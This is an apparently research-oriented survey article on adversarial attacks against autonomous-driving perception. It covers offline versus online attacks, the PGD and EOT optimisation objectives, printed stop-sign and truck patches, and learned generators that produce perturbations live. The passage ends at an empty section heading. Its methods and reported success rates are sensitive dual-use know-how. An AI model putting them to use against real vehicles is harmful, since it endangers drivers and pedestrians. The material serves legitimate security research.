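# Offline and online adversarial attacks on driving perception, and why attacks tuned to one vehicle or scene fail elsewhere

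## What offline and online attacks on driving perception are

An adversarial attack on driving perception is a change to what a vehicle's sensors record, designed to make the vehicle's software misinterpret the data. The change can be faint noise in a camera image or a printed pattern on the back of a truck. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a survey of 237 papers by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, traces the idea to 2013 work in which changes too small for people to notice made neural networks misread images.

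Attacking a moving car's perception is harder than attacking a single picture because the car records many images a second, from changing distances and angles and in changing light. The attack has to work in enough of those images to affect how the car drives. An offline attack uses a fixed pattern prepared beforehand. In an online attack, the attacker changes the pattern while the car is in range.

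### From a camera image to a steering command

Suppose a car with a front camera approaches a stationary van. In a conventional, or modular, driving system, the image passes through a chain of separate programs, beginning with a detector. The detector is usually a neural network such as YOLO, and it outputs a large array of candidate boxes, each with a class ("car", "pedestrian") and a confidence score. Several candidates normally overlap on the same van, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident one and discards the rest.

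A tracker then matches the surviving boxes with those from earlier frames. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts where each object should be next and corrects the prediction with the new detection. The tracker can therefore keep following a van that the detector misses for one frame. The planner uses the tracked objects and the route to produce waypoints, the positions the car should reach over the next few seconds. A controller turns the waypoints into steering, throttle and brake commands. As the car moves, the camera records a slightly different scene and the cycle repeats.

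Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris (2022), in *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles*, attack a small version of this chain, in which a vehicle follows a target by keeping the target's box in the middle of the image and within a certain range of sizes. An attacker who moves the box therefore also moves the vehicle. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues point out more generally that later stages take the output of perception as their input, with little human oversight, so an early error can cascade. The error can also disappear at a later stage, as the tracker example suggests, and experiments are needed to find out how often each happens.

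The alternative to modular design is end-to-end driving, in which learned models translate sensor input directly into control decisions such as a steering angle (*Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, 2019). *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the field is moving towards end-to-end designs, partly through large models that combine vision, language and action.

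Many recent end-to-end systems output a path, which a conventional controller follows. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) examines four such planners. An encoder first turns images from several cameras into a bird's-eye view, a map of the scene's features as seen from above. The planner holds a fixed set of candidate paths, 20 in DiffusionDrive and 16,384 in GTRS-Dense. A learned scoring head scores each candidate using the feature map, and the planner returns the highest-scoring path. None of the four then runs a simple geometric check on whether that path would hit the van.

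If a safe path scores only slightly higher than a dangerous one, a small perturbation can reverse their ranking and give the car a completely different path rather than a slightly worse one. Bouzidi and colleagues argue that such margins are often small, but they describe one family of planners. A system with an independent safety check after the scoring head would not have the same weakness.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

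An adversarial example is an input that differs slightly from an ordinary one and causes a wrong output. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) writes the condition as $f(x^{adv}) \neq y$, where $f$ is the model, $x^{adv}$ the altered input and $y$ the correct output. To find such an input, the attacker uses the loss $L$, the number that measures how far the model's output lies from the correct one. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the loss small. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large:

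$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\delta$ is the perturbation (one number for every colour value of every pixel) and $\epsilon$ is the limit on the perturbation's size. The subscript $p$ specifies how size is measured. With the common choice $p=\infty$, size means the largest single change. Bouzidi and colleagues use $\epsilon = 8/255$, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

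The standard solution method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. Bouzidi and colleagues run 20 rounds for each image. Their loss is higher for paths that run straight ahead too fast, drift sideways or brake abruptly, so the perturbation pushes the output toward dangerous driving. Because this loss doesn't compare the output with a correct answer, the attacker needs no labelled data.

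A steering model may predict an angle rather than a class, so an attack on it can't be measured by misclassification. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference between the predictions with and without the perturbation, $|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|$, and counts an attack as successful when this difference exceeds a threshold. In one of the paper's illustrations, an imperceptible perturbation changes the predicted angle from 0.1° to 21°.

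The objective above contains a single image, so a perturbation can score well on it without working on the next frame, let alone on another street. A universal perturbation has to meet a harder condition, because the same $\delta$ must cause a large enough error on most images from a stated set. That set can be narrower than the word "universal" suggests. Zhang and colleagues use the images from one driving record, for example of a car stopping for a pedestrian who steps into the road. Bouzidi and colleagues train most of their "universal" patches on one driving log and evaluate them on scenes from the same log.

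Perturbations can be added to the image data or placed in the scene. A pixel perturbation alters the data between the camera and the model, so the attacker needs access to the camera feed. The change to each pixel is small, but it can cover the whole frame. An adversarial patch is a bounded pattern, printed or shown on a screen, that sits in the scene. It can use any colours because only its area is limited. Bouzidi and colleagues, for example, scale theirs to half the height and half the width of the box around a nearby vehicle. Adversarial camouflage extends the pattern over much of a vehicle's body, which gives the attacker more surface and makes the result depend on the body's shape.

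For a patch or a camouflage, adding $\delta$ to $x$ is only an approximation. Distance, angle, light and the camera's processing all change the pattern before it reaches the model, so an attacker who wants it to keep working has to allow for them during optimisation. Many studies that use the word "physical" never make a physical object. Bouzidi and colleagues' patch, for example, exists only as pixels that a program pastes into recorded images.

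### Three meanings of "offline" and "online"

Researchers use "offline" and "online" for at least three different distinctions, and a result that seems decisive under one may not bear on another.

The most literal distinction between offline and online attacks is when the perturbation is computed. Yoon and colleagues call an attack online when it generates perturbations in real time from the live image stream. They use a trained network that outputs a perturbation for each incoming image without repeated optimisation. They class some earlier attacks as offline even though those attacks optimised a new patch for every frame. Such methods need a full round of computation for each image, which takes a varying amount of time, and in one case the researchers had marked the patch area in every video frame by hand. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) uses "online" in a similar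 way for attacks on collaborative perception, in which vehicles exchange processed sensor data. At each frame, the attacker observes the scene, re-optimises the false data for the frames still to come, and sends the next piece, which cannot be changed afterwards.

Bouzidi and colleagues define the terms differently. Their "online" attack optimises a separate perturbation for each frame, while their "offline" attack applies one universal perturbation to all frames. Both run on recorded scenes. Each per-frame perturbation takes one to two seconds to compute, during which a car at 50 km/h travels roughly 14 to 28 metres. The comparison measures how much fitting the perturbation to each frame improves the attack, but it does not establish that anyone could do this on a moving car.

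The terms "offline" and "online" can also describe how a network is tested. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, call a test offline when the network processes stored images and the researchers measure its prediction error. This test is open-loop because the network's steering command doesn't affect the next image. In their online test, which is closed-loop, the network steers a simulated car, its commands change the camera's view, and the researchers record whether the car strays 1.5 metres or more from the centre of its lane. A follow-up, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), found that the two kinds of test often disagree, because errors can accumulate only when the car acts on them.

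Paper titles don't reliably show how an attack was tested. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), for example, is an open-loop study of recorded driving at an intersection. Bouzidi and colleagues describe their scoring as closed-loop because a program simulates the car following the chosen path. But the simulation produces no new camera images, so the planner has no chance to recover or make matters worse.

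The definition in *UniAda* mixes the first and third meanings. Zhang and colleagues define an offline attack as one that applies its perturbation to a fixed dataset the attacker acquired beforehand, needs no live interaction with the target system, and is usually judged by prediction error. Yoon and colleagues classify attacks by when the perturbation is computed. The two definitions agree on most published attacks but differ on cases that matter here. Suppose an attacker computes one perturbation from last week's video and adds it to a car's camera feed today. Yoon and colleagues would call this attack offline, because the computation ended before the drive. Under the *UniAda* definition it is hard to classify, because the perturbation came from a fixed dataset but now acts on a live system. Conversely, if someone ran Yoon and colleagues' network on stored video, it would still produce perturbations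 at live speed, but the *UniAda* definition would make the attack offline.

Zhang and colleagues also describe the offline white-box attack as the most significant threat to deep learning systems, because the attacker has full access to the model and can interact with it many times. This is a good reason to expect a strong effect on the recorded images, but not to expect the same effect on a road that the dataset did not contain.

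"Offline" and "online" are least confusing when they refer only to timing. In an offline attack, the attacker computes the perturbation before the encounter and does not change it during the encounter. In an online attack, the attacker computes, selects or switches the perturbation during the encounter, in response to live input. "Universal" and "per-frame" can describe the second distinction, and "open-loop" and "closed-loop" the third.

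Some online attacks prepare their patterns in advance and only select or trigger them on the road. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a bank of patches made offline. A car with a screen on its rear drives ahead of the target, watches it through a rear-facing camera and selects the patch to show. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses a fixed printed pattern that stays harmless until an acoustic signal disturbs the camera and distorts the image in the way the pattern was designed for. *SwitchPatch* (2025) is a borderline case. Its static patch has different effects under different predefined environmental conditions, so the attack is online if the attacker changes those conditions in response to the traffic and offline if the attacker leaves them to chance.

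| Kind of attack | Example | What changes during the encounter | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation for one recorded image | Zhang and colleagues: noise that moves one predicted steering angle from 0.1° to 21° | Nothing; the image is a recording | Offline |
| Universal perturbation | Bouzidi and colleagues: the same noise in every frame of the front camera | Nothing | Offline |
| Per-frame perturbation, made live | Yoon and colleagues: a network outputs new noise for each incoming image | The perturbation itself | Online |
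| Prepared set, selected live | Sun and colleagues: a screen shows one patch from a bank | The choice of patch | Online |
| Pattern switched by a trigger | Zhu and colleagues: a sound signal activates a printed patch | Whether the pattern takes effect | Online, if the attacker times the signal to the traffic |

"Adaptive" also has several meanings. Yoon and colleagues' perturbations are adaptive in that they change with each image. In security research, an adaptive attacker is more often one who knows the defence and designs around it. *AD$^2$* (2026), which presents a detector for attacks on driving systems, uses the word in this sense when it leaves adaptive attacks to future work. The security sense does not depend on whether the pattern changes, so even a fixed sticker can be adaptive. In *UniAda*, the word refers to the weights that balance steering errors against speed errors during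 optimisation.

### What the attacker knows, and which vehicle is meant

A white-box attacker has the victim model's weights and can compute the gradients that the objective above requires. A black-box attacker has no access to the weights or gradients, but can query the model by submitting many inputs and estimate the gradient from the outputs. Yoon and colleagues point out that a system in a changing environment may not supply enough samples for this, and *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* rules out query-based attacks on live driving because they take too long. A black-box attacker can also optimise the perturbation against a surrogate, a model that the attacker does possess, and hope that it transfers to the victim. The more the two models differ, the weaker the perturbation is against the victim.

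"Grey-box" describes attacks between white-box and black-box, but authors use the term differently. In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a grey-box attacker may know the type of network or how it combines its sensors, but not its weights. Sun and colleagues' grey-box attacker has the weights, or a representative model with similar behaviour, but lacks the car's live outputs and planned route. Most other authors would call that white-box.

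Knowing the model is also separate from having access to its input. Yoon and colleagues describe an online attack in which malware inside the victim's software reads and alters the image stream. The attacker in Sun and colleagues' work, also online, has no access to the victim's system and has to infer its behaviour from outside.

The claim that an attack tuned to one vehicle fails on another is also ambiguous, because "vehicle" can mean the carrier, which bears the pattern, or the victim, whose perception the pattern misleads. In *Beyond Crash*, the carrier is the car in front, which has the screen, and the victim is the car behind. Changing the carrier changes the size and curves of the surface and which parts of the pattern are visible from a given angle. Bouzidi and colleagues place their patch on cars 3.5 to 6.5 metres long and on buses and trucks 8 to 16 metres long, resizing it to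 fit. Changing the victim changes the camera, its mounting position, the image processing and the model itself. Sun and colleagues assume that a victim's make and model give the attacker a good idea of which driving model it runs. A pixel perturbation has no carrier, so a study of pixel noise cannot show what happens when the same pattern moves from a saloon to a van.

There are three views on how much the difference between offline and online attacks matters. The first is that an attacker can fix a pattern in advance and expect it to work across conditions, provided the optimisation covers enough angles, distances and scenes. The second, which is close to Yoon and colleagues' position, is that a moving vehicle's surroundings change too much for a fixed pattern, so only an attack that adapts to live input will keep working. The third is sceptical of both, on the grounds that error rates measured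 on models are weak evidence of how vehicles behave. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* was an early example of this third view.

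## The case for attacks prepared in advance

People who think a fixed pattern can work across conditions argue first that the attacker has little to do during the encounter. A printed sign needs no power, no link to the car and nobody watching the traffic. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) chose road signs for *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* partly because an attacker with no control over a vehicle's systems may still be able to alter the objects the vehicle relies on.

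Preparing in advance also gives the attacker plenty of time. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) note in *ShapeShifter* that someone who has the model's weights can study the model first and doesn't need to construct the perturbation in real time. An offline attacker can spend days on one pattern and discard the versions that fail, while an online attacker has a fraction of a second for each frame.

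A printed pattern stays the same while the camera's view of it changes, so proponents of prepared attacks build those changes into the optimisation. Cars approach a stop sign along a road, from far to near, at angles that the road's layout limits, so an attacker can photograph or simulate much of this variation in advance. In *Security of Camera-based Perception for Autonomous Driving under Adversarial Attack*, a 2021 workshop demonstration, DiPalma, Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who has already collected sensor data on the target road. The pattern also doesn't have to work in every frame.

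### One pattern for many images and many views

For a universal perturbation, the attacker replaces the single-image loss in the earlier objective with the average loss over $N$ images:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L\big(f(x_n+\delta),\,y_n\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

The optimiser computes a gradient for each image, averages the gradients and uses the result to move the perturbation $\delta$ a small step. Averaging counteracts changes that raise the loss on one frame but lower it on most others, so the perturbation comes to depend on features that many of the images share. This method is enough for noise in a camera feed, because each value of $\delta$ always lands on the same pixel.

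A pattern on a sign lands on different pixels in every frame, and it also looks larger, more slanted or darker. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation (EOT) to deal with this. They treat everything that happens between the object's surface and the model's input as a transformation $t$. One $t$ might be "seen from the left, slightly too bright, with some camera noise". The attacker chooses a distribution $T$ of such transformations and looks for the pattern $z$ that does best on average:

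$$\max_{z}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^{*}\mid t(z)\big)-\lambda\, d\big(t(z),\,t(z_0)\big)\Big]$$

Here $y^{*}$ is the wrong class the attacker wants, $P$ is the probability the model gives it, and $z_0$ is the object's original appearance. The second term penalizes visible change, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The distance $d$ compares the original and altered objects after the transformation, so that it measures how different they look to the camera.

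Nobody can calculate this expectation exactly, so the optimiser estimates it by sampling. Each round has four steps:

1. Sample a batch of conditions from $T$, such as distances, angles and light levels.
2. Apply the pattern to the object and render the object under each condition.
3. Run the model on every rendering and average the loss.
4. Work out how that average changes with each colour value in the pattern, adjust the pattern, and start again with new conditions.

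The last step requires passing a gradient back through the rendering. For a fixed pose this is fairly simple, because each pixel of the rendered image is a weighted sum of pixels in the pattern plus a constant. The optimiser recalculates the weights for every new pose.

Universal perturbations use an average over images, while EOT uses an average over views of one object. In preliminary experiments, Athalye and colleagues found that universal perturbations were not inherently robust to transformation. An attack on a road sign needs both kinds of average, so Chen and colleagues sample backgrounds and transformations together.

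### The dispute over stop signs

In July 2017 it was unclear whether attacks prepared in advance would work on a road. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that a moving car was naturally protected because its distance and angle to a sign keep changing. They photographed stop signs from a car and altered the images with three standard attacks to make the YOLO detector miss the signs. They printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The perturbations were large, up to 51 steps on the 0-to-255 colour scale.

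Lu and colleagues mainly measured the destruction rate, the share of adversarial images that stop being adversarial once printed and photographed. For the iterative attack, which takes repeated small gradient steps, the rate rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres. For the other two attacks, it rose from 51% to 93% and from 78% to 82%. They also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with the detector running. YOLO misclassified one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames, but otherwise treated altered and unaltered prints alike. They concluded that a perturbed sign would fool a car only from a narrow range of distances, and that a majority vote over successive frames would correct the mistake.

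The far-distance figures are weaker evidence than they look, because YOLO found only 28% of even the unaltered prints at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues also acknowledged that they had barely tested angle and that their attack on the detector was not ideal, since it disturbed all of YOLO's outputs instead of concentrating on the stop-sign score. Distance did not always weaken an attack, as some prints made to fool a sign classifier worked better from 1.5 metres than from 0.5, probably because their patterns were coarser.

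More importantly, each perturbation was optimised on a single image, and none of the three attacks sampled different distances or angles. The experiment therefore showed that a pattern made for one view tends to fail in others. It did not test whether a pattern made for many views would also fail, and the paper ended its discussion with that question.

Athalye and colleagues showed that attacks on image classifiers can be prepared in advance to work under varied viewing conditions. They took 1,000 photographs, chose a random wrong class for each, and tested every adversarial version under 1,000 random changes of scale, rotation, brightness, noise and position. On average, the classifier gave the chosen wrong class in 96.4% of trials. For 200 simulated three-dimensional objects, the average was 83.4%, though the attack succeeded much less often on a minority of them. They then 3D-printed a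 turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. The classifier called the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in 2. It called the baseball an espresso in 59 and a baseball in 10.

The turtle was strong evidence that an attack can survive changes in angle, but weaker evidence that it can survive changes in distance. The optimisation covered every rotation, but it varied the simulated camera's distance only between 2.5 and 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2. When a car approaches a sign from 250 feet to 5 feet, the distance changes by a factor of 50.

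Eykholt and colleagues attacked full-size road signs. Their method also averages over sampled conditions, but it combines synthetic changes with real photographs of signs taken at different distances, at different angles and in different light. They argued that simulation alone can miss physical effects. Athalye and colleagues objected that this approach requires many photographs and does not extend easily to three-dimensional objects. Eykholt's sticker method confines the perturbation to patches that resemble graffiti and penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce.

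The group attacked two sign classifiers it had built, one trained on American signs and one mainly on German ones. In the laboratory, it photographed each sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60°. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier mistook the sign for a particular speed limit chosen in advance. Abstract black and white stickers succeeded in all 15 positions against the first classifier and in 80% against the second. Stickers that spelled out words succeeded in two thirds. The group then filmed the signs from a car on a straight track, starting about 250 feet away and driving at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. The abstract stickers succeeded in 84.8% of these frames against the first classifier and 87.5% against the second. At these rates, the attack would defeat a simple majority vote across frames unless the frames in which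 it failed came close together.

In this experiment, though, a person had cropped each image to the sign before the classifier received it. When Eykholt and colleagues cropped the images at random instead, the first classifier gave the attackers' intended answer in 70% of cases on average and the second in 60%, although the classifiers still misread the sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

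Cropping was the centre of the reply in October 2017. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran YOLO and a second detector, Faster R-CNN, on the sticker experiment's own pictures and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as the real ones. A car, they argued, has no use for a classifier that needs a neatly cropped sign. It needs a detector, which has to find the sign first, and they gave several reasons why a detector should be harder to fool:

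- Cropping to the sign's edges and resizing the result removes most of the effect of distance and slant, which was the effect in dispute.
- The classifiers worked on images of 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker had few pixels to change. Each of YOLO's predictions draws on at least 64 by 64.
- Detectors place their boxes imprecisely, so the pattern reaches the classification stage in a slightly different position each time.
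- A detector also uses the surroundings of the sign, which a sticker doesn't alter.

The test by Lu and colleagues was also confounded, because Eykholt and colleagues had optimised the stickers against two small classifiers and never against YOLO or Faster R-CNN. The stickers may have failed because detectors are harder to fool, or because they had not been made for these models. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector.

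That changed within two months, partly through their own work. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), Lu, Sibai and Fabry made physical objects that fooled a detector, though their method needed large perturbations. In the same month, Eykholt's group released *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), which reported stickers that fooled YOLO and, less directly, Faster R-CNN, but did not yet disclose the algorithm. The full paper, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), acknowledges that the sceptics were partly right, since the perturbations from the original sticker paper were not sufficient against detectors and the group had to extend the method. The new stickers fooled a later version of YOLO in 85% of video frames in the laboratory and 63.5% outdoors.

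Chen and colleagues used EOT against Faster R-CNN in a way that addresses the argument about imprecise boxes. Faster R-CNN first proposes many overlapping regions that may contain an object, then classifies each one. In every round of optimisation, the detector proposes its regions and the attack averages the loss over all of them, so the pattern has to work for many slightly different boxes as well as many views.

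They printed three altered stop signs, one designed to be detected as a person, one as a sports ball, and one as anything except a stop sign. In a car park, they placed each altered sign beside a real one and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet away at 5 to 15 mph. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame, so distance alone did not cause the failures on the altered sign.

| Intended wrong class | Frames | Detected as a stop sign | Detected as something else | Not detected |
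|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Any | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

The detector missed the altered signs more often than it misclassified them as the attacker intended, but a missed sign is just as bad when the car should stop.

These results answered the question Lu's group posed in 2017 by showing that a fixed printed pattern can fool a particular detector through almost an entire approach. But the evidence was one low-speed video per sign, and the attackers had full access to the detector. The same signs mostly failed against other detectors. Chen and colleagues also describe their patterns as overt and doubt that many real systems use an off-the-shelf detector like the one they attacked.

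Other critics questioned whether the stop-sign attack deserved so much attention. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that an attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down with far less effort and expertise. Signs also blow over in the wind, so cars already have to cope with missing ones. DiPalma and colleagues add that advanced driving systems can get the positions of signs from a detailed map. Both objections are good arguments against stop signs as a target, but they are weaker against a pattern that hides another vehicle, because no map records where a truck has just stopped.

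### UniAda and the meaning of "universal"

The stop-sign experiments attacked models that recognise objects. UniAda applies the universal objective to end-to-end models that output steering and speed. Zhang and colleagues posted the paper in April 2026, but the manuscript has a 2023 identifier and the driving models it attacks date from 2019 and 2022, so its results are best read as part of the method's history.

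For each frame, UniAda measures how far the perturbation has shifted a prediction in the direction the attacker wants. With $\Delta$ for that shift and $\beta$ for a constant, the loss to be minimised is

$$L=\frac{1}{\beta}\,e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

The loss falls steeply while $\Delta$ is small and flattens once $\Delta$ is large. Frames where $\Delta$ is already large therefore contribute little to the next update, which depends mainly on frames where $\Delta$ is still small. This suits an attacker who wants an error in as many frames as possible. UniAda sums the loss over all frames and over both steering and acceleration, and it keeps adjusting the weights on steering and acceleration so that neither gets far ahead of the other.

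Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 14 short urban videos, 7 from the CARLA driving simulator and 7 from real roads. In every case they tried to make the model steer right and accelerate. The paper's headline figure, a steering error above 3.5° on 96.3% of images, covers only the simulated videos and one of the three models, CILRS.

| Model | Videos | Average steering error | Frames with error above 3.5° | Frames with error above 28° |
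|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | 7 simulated | 29.2° | 96.3% | 45.4% |
| CILR | 7 simulated | 25.6° | 90.5% | 45.1% |
| MotionTransformer | 7 real | 3.5° | 33.5% | 5.3% |

The attack was much weaker on real video, even though the noise limit was higher (5 colour steps instead of 2). Zhang and colleagues suggest that MotionTransformer was less affected because it also uses optical flow, an estimate of motion between frames, which they left unperturbed. They may be right, but the experiment can't confirm it because the model and the type of video changed together, and either could have weakened the attack.

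The videos contain between 15 and 66 frames each. UniAda optimised a separate perturbation for each video using all of its frames, and Zhang and colleagues calculated the success rate on those same frames, so it is equivalent to a score on training data. They report no results on held-out images. The result shows that one faint noise pattern can disturb these models on nearly every frame of a short clip. It doesn't measure how much the success rate would drop on new frames, even those from the next few seconds of the same drive.

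UniAda exceeded the 3.5° threshold on 96.3% of frames for CILRS, while a competing image-specific attack, which fits new noise to each frame, did so on only 86.2%. The difference must come from the loss functions and the quality of the optimisation, because universal noise isn't inherently stronger. Under the same size limit, an attacker who can choose new noise for every frame could use UniAda's noise each time and do equally well.

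### What the average leaves out

EOT has the same weakness in a less obvious form. Researchers usually measure its success rate on new samples, but in simulation those samples come from the distribution the attacker chose. Athalye and colleagues state that the method gives no guarantees outside that distribution. Physical tests are more demanding because they include effects that nobody modelled, and they sometimes expose conditions outside the range the attacker sampled. In Chen and colleagues' indoor tests, the sign designed to be detected as a person worked in 13 of 15 photographs. From 5 feet away at an angle of 60°, however, Faster R-CNN recognised all three altered signs as stop signs. The researchers attributed this to not having simulated the distortion caused by such a steep view. This gap would matter little to an attacker, since a car that close to the sign should already have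 braked, but the same gap at 100 feet would matter much more.

An attacker can't make a pattern work everywhere by sampling every possible condition. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider distribution of conditions generally requires a larger perturbation, and that for a wide enough distribution no adversarial pattern exists. A more robust pattern is therefore usually more visible. When Chen and colleagues printed a fainter version of the person sign, the success rate in the same 15 positions fell from 87% to 13%.

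The EOT objective is an average, so it also does not reflect the order in which failures occur. If a pattern works in 85% of frames, the objective gives the same score whether the remaining 15% are scattered through the approach or form one unbroken stretch. Scattered detections may not be enough for a tracker to establish that an object is there, whereas an unbroken stretch could give the car time to detect the object and brake.

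One response is to sample only conditions that match the planned attack. DiPalma and colleagues did this for a patch on the back of a box truck, using rotations, changes of size and crops based on what a following car would see. In their simulation, Baidu's Apollo driving system stopped behind a truck with a harmless patch but failed to detect the truck with the adversarial one. They published videos of the demonstration but no success rates. Sampling fewer conditions allows the patch to be optimised for the views that matter for one truck on one road, but leaves it untested on any other. If the pattern covers a whole car, the attacker also has to sample body shapes.

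## The case for attacks that adapt to live input

An attacker who prints a pattern has to decide beforehand which conditions to allow for. Watching the road during the attack reduces this guesswork. Yoon and colleagues similarly argue that perturbations made offline don't account for how the scene changes while a vehicle drives or flies.

The victim's behaviour changes too, partly because of the attack. A patch that makes a car steer right continues to do so even after the car has turned far enough, while the car's planner keeps trying to return to its route. Sun and colleagues therefore treat their attack as a control problem, in which the attacker watches the victim's path and keeps correcting it. A printed patch is also always active. *SwitchPatch* notes that it may therefore affect any autonomous vehicle that sees it, which makes discovery more likely.

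In principle, adapting can't make an attack weaker. Let $s$ be the situation at one moment, $o$ the part of it that the attacker observes, and $L(\delta,s)$ the error that the pattern $\delta$ causes. Let $g$ be a rule that turns observations into patterns. Then

$$\max_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(\delta,s)\big]\;\le\;\max_{g}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(g(o),s)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{\delta} L(\delta,s)\big]$$

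The left-hand term is what the best fixed pattern achieves. The middle term is what the best rule for reacting to the attacker's observations achieves. It is at least as large as the left-hand term, because a rule may ignore the observations and always return the fixed pattern. The right-hand term is what an attacker who knows everything about the situation and computes instantly achieves. *DynamicPAE* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines its attack as the search for a rule that reacts to observations. But a real attacker may find only a poor rule, or apply a good one too late, and then a well-made fixed pattern can work better.

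### The time limit

At 30 frames a second, a new image arrives every 33 milliseconds, which is much faster than iterative optimisation can produce a perturbation. Yoon and colleagues' iterative attack produced a new one only about once a second, even with just 20 steps per image. Bouzidi and colleagues' per-frame attack takes one to two seconds, so its perturbation is 30 to 60 frames late, and a car at 50 km/h has travelled 14 to 28 metres by then.

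A perturbation that arrives late can still reach the camera image, but on a later frame than the one the attacker computed it for. The attacker is then in effect using a fixed pattern that was never optimised to be robust.

The delay matters more when the camera's view has changed more, and distance travelled is a poor measure of that change. When a car follows a truck along a straight motorway, the truck looks almost the same in the camera image a second later. At a junction, the road, the traffic and the viewing angle can all change within a second. Slow optimisation is therefore a bigger problem at junctions than in steady following.

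### Generators that replace the optimisation

The attacker can meet the limit by training a neural network beforehand, so that each new frame needs only one quick calculation.

Yoon and colleagues combine several such networks. The first takes the camera image and the coordinates of a box, and produces noise intended to make the YOLOv5 detector report an object only in that box. A second network estimates from earlier images what the vehicle and its surroundings are doing. A reinforcement-learning agent, which learns from rewards by trial and error, uses this estimate to choose a box that will lead the vehicle off course.

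They tested the attack in four simulated settings. Each figure below is the percentage of 50 episodes, the last ten from each of five training runs, that ended in a collision.

| Setting | No attack | Iterative attack | Generator and agent | With state estimate added | With state estimate and on-off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone approaching a car | 0% | 0% | 74% | 76% | 52% |
| Driving among cars and trucks | 0% | 0% | 18% | 36% | 20% |
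| Following one car | 0% | 30% | 66% | 74% | 76% |
| Following a car in traffic | 6% | 4% | 30% | 2% | 10% |

The learned attacks did better than the last row suggests, because the agent in that setting was rewarded for letting the car in front get more than 50 metres away rather than for causing a crash. The attack with the state estimate ended with an average reward of 9.9, compared with 3.2 for the iterative attack and 3.7 with no attack.

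In the first three settings, Yoon and colleagues let the iterative attack change the image much more than their own learned attack, with a scale factor of 0.8 against 0.05. It still caused fewer collisions, which is good evidence that a slow attack is at a disadvantage. But the comparison doesn't isolate speed, because a person placed the false box by hand for the iterative attack, while a trained agent chose it for the learned attack. In the traffic setting, both attacks had the same limit of 0.05, and Yoon and colleagues found that the iterative attack became just as effective once they raised its limit above 0.2. An attacker can therefore make up for slowness with stronger noise, but the attack becomes easier to notice.

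The collision rates were also measured in the settings where the networks had trained. The perturbation changes with every frame, but the rule that produces it was learned beforehand and can fail on an unfamiliar street, just as a printed pattern can. In a physical test, the researchers attacked a small indoor drone that was tracking a bottle. The attack made the drone crash after ten minutes of training on the live system, but few attackers would get that long to train on the same passing car.

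Hu and colleagues removed the need for access to the victim's software. Their generator takes input from the attacker's own camera and shows the resulting patch on a display. It produces a patch in about 11 milliseconds on a laptop graphics card, while a car at 50 km/h moves 15 centimetres, though the camera and display add further delay. The iterative method they compared it with took 175 to 703 seconds for a batch of 32 images, or roughly 5 to 22 seconds per image.

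Most of the tests involved detecting people in photographs. These tests measured average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. Across six detectors and two photograph collections, the generator reduced average precision by 58.8 percentage points on average, 2.07 times the reduction from existing fixed patterns. All the attackers in this comparison had access to the detectors' weights.

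A generator is faster than iterative optimisation, but its attack is weaker when the patch always sits in exactly the same place relative to the person. In that setting, 128 steps of iterative optimisation took 18 seconds and cut one detector's average precision to 3.4%, while the generator took 0.09 seconds and cut it to 13.7%. When the patch's position, size and angle varied at random, the generator did better than even 2,048 optimisation steps.

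### How much of the gain comes from adapting

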